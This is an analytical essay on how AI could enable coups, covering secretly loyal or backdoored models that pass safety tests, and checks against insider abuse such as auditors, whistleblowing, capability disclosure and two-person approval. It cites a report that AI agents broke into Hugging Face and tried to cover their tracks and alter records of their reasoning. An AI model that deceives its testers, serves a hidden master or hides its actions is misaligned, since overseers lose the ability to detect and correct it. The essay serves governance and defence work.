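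*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of government or military commander could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that the systems pass their safety tests, are deployed in a government or army, and later help those leaders take power. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

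Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only 10 people, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a secret loyalty from a simpler backdoor. A model with a backdoor misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger, and researchers have already built such models. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for its hidden master in many situations and decide for itself when to act. Because it would need no trigger, testers could not expose it by finding the right phrase. They count insiders among the likely attackers. Leaders are especially dangerous insiders because they may control both the training and the tests.

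Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but that they might gain these abilities soon. Recent events make their judgment less reassuring. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said in a September briefing that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. A model secretly loyal to a would-be dictator would need the same skills, although these agents were not serving one.

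The coup argument also assumes that AI can reliably replace soldiers and officials, and that governments will let it. Exclusive access matters only if it lasts long enough to use, and in 2026 OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. But outsiders can compare only the models they know about. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Companies may become less willing to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Insiders would then gain a larger advantage without outsiders noticing.

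### Four checks and their cost in leaks

The table uses the earlier example of a company where 50 people know the methods. It shows how several checks would change the chance that the methods leak within five years, if overseers are as likely to leak as staff. The group sizes are invented.

| Check | People who know the methods | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 39% |
| Three independent groups of ten with full access | 80 | 55% |
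| One confidential overseer with a staff of ten and full access | 60 | 45% |
| A whistleblowing office of five that learns the methods after three years | 50, then 55 | 41% |
| Public disclosure of capabilities without methods | 50 | 39% |

Giving several independent groups full access provides the strongest protection, because a leader would have to deceive or corrupt all of them, but it also adds the most leak risk. Those who worry more about theft by rivals reply that a spy will look for the weakest group, and that ten careless people who each leak ten times as often as an ordinary employee add as much risk as 100 ordinary employees. But most groups don't need full access. Davidson and his coauthors recommend letting several parties use capable systems, which prevents anyone from having exclusive access without revealing how the systems work. They also advise governments to buy AI for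 critical uses from several suppliers. If one company's AI had a hidden loyalty, it would then not control every critical use, and nobody would have to learn another company's methods.

Confidential reporting to an overseer can also leave out methods. California requires large AI developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. *Risk Reporting* recommends putting details about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide. Anyone who stole the annex would learn where the company was weakest, which is a good reason to demand strong security at the regulator. A larger problem is that the company writes its own report. If the government is the danger, reporting to one of its agencies may help it. An overseer that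 answers to several parties, as the seven members of Congress did, is harder for one leader to control.

Protected whistleblowing doesn't let anyone new into the secret until someone sees a reason to report. California's law protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they go to the press. A spy might pose as a whistleblower, which is a good reason to restrict technical details to an office cleared to receive them. If employees trust that office, it might also prevent leaks, since Frederic Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun went outside only after their superiors had ignored them. If it lowered each person's yearly chance of leaking from 1 in 500 to 1 in 600, the overall chance of a leak would fall to 35 percent,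 lower than with no check at all. Unexplained dismissals such as those at OpenAI probably make leaks more likely.

A company can also disclose what its best internal system can do, who may use it and for what, without explaining how it works. This still reveals the company's progress, and people who fear a close race can object that such news may make a rival less careful or show it which research is worth funding. They could accept private disclosure to an overseer, or a delay before publication. However, a statement of capabilities would not expose a secret loyalty in the system. Auditors looking for one may need to see the training data and the model itself, and METR cannot fully do this at Anthropic while the company withholds its model architectures.

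People who put preventing theft first argue that a rival dictatorship has no independent auditors or protected whistleblowers, so power might end up in even fewer hands if it stole the best AI. They also point out that spies have stolen secrets many times, while no AI company's leaders are known to have attempted a coup. Those who want more witnesses reply that a successful coup could be permanent, while a leak may shorten the lead by a few months.

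Suppose that in the opening example there is a 5 percent chance that the leaders attempt a serious abuse within five years, and that any report would stop them. Telling 50 people is then better than telling 10 only if an unopposed abuse would do more than roughly 17 times as much harm as a leak. That ratio is high for most corporate misconduct, but not for the permanent seizure of a country.

Some protections reduce both dangers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. Requiring two people to approve any change to a model's training makes it harder for either a spy or a chief executive to tamper with the model. But the rule restrains the chief executive only if he cannot choose both people, and the logs help only if someone he cannot dismiss keeps a copy.
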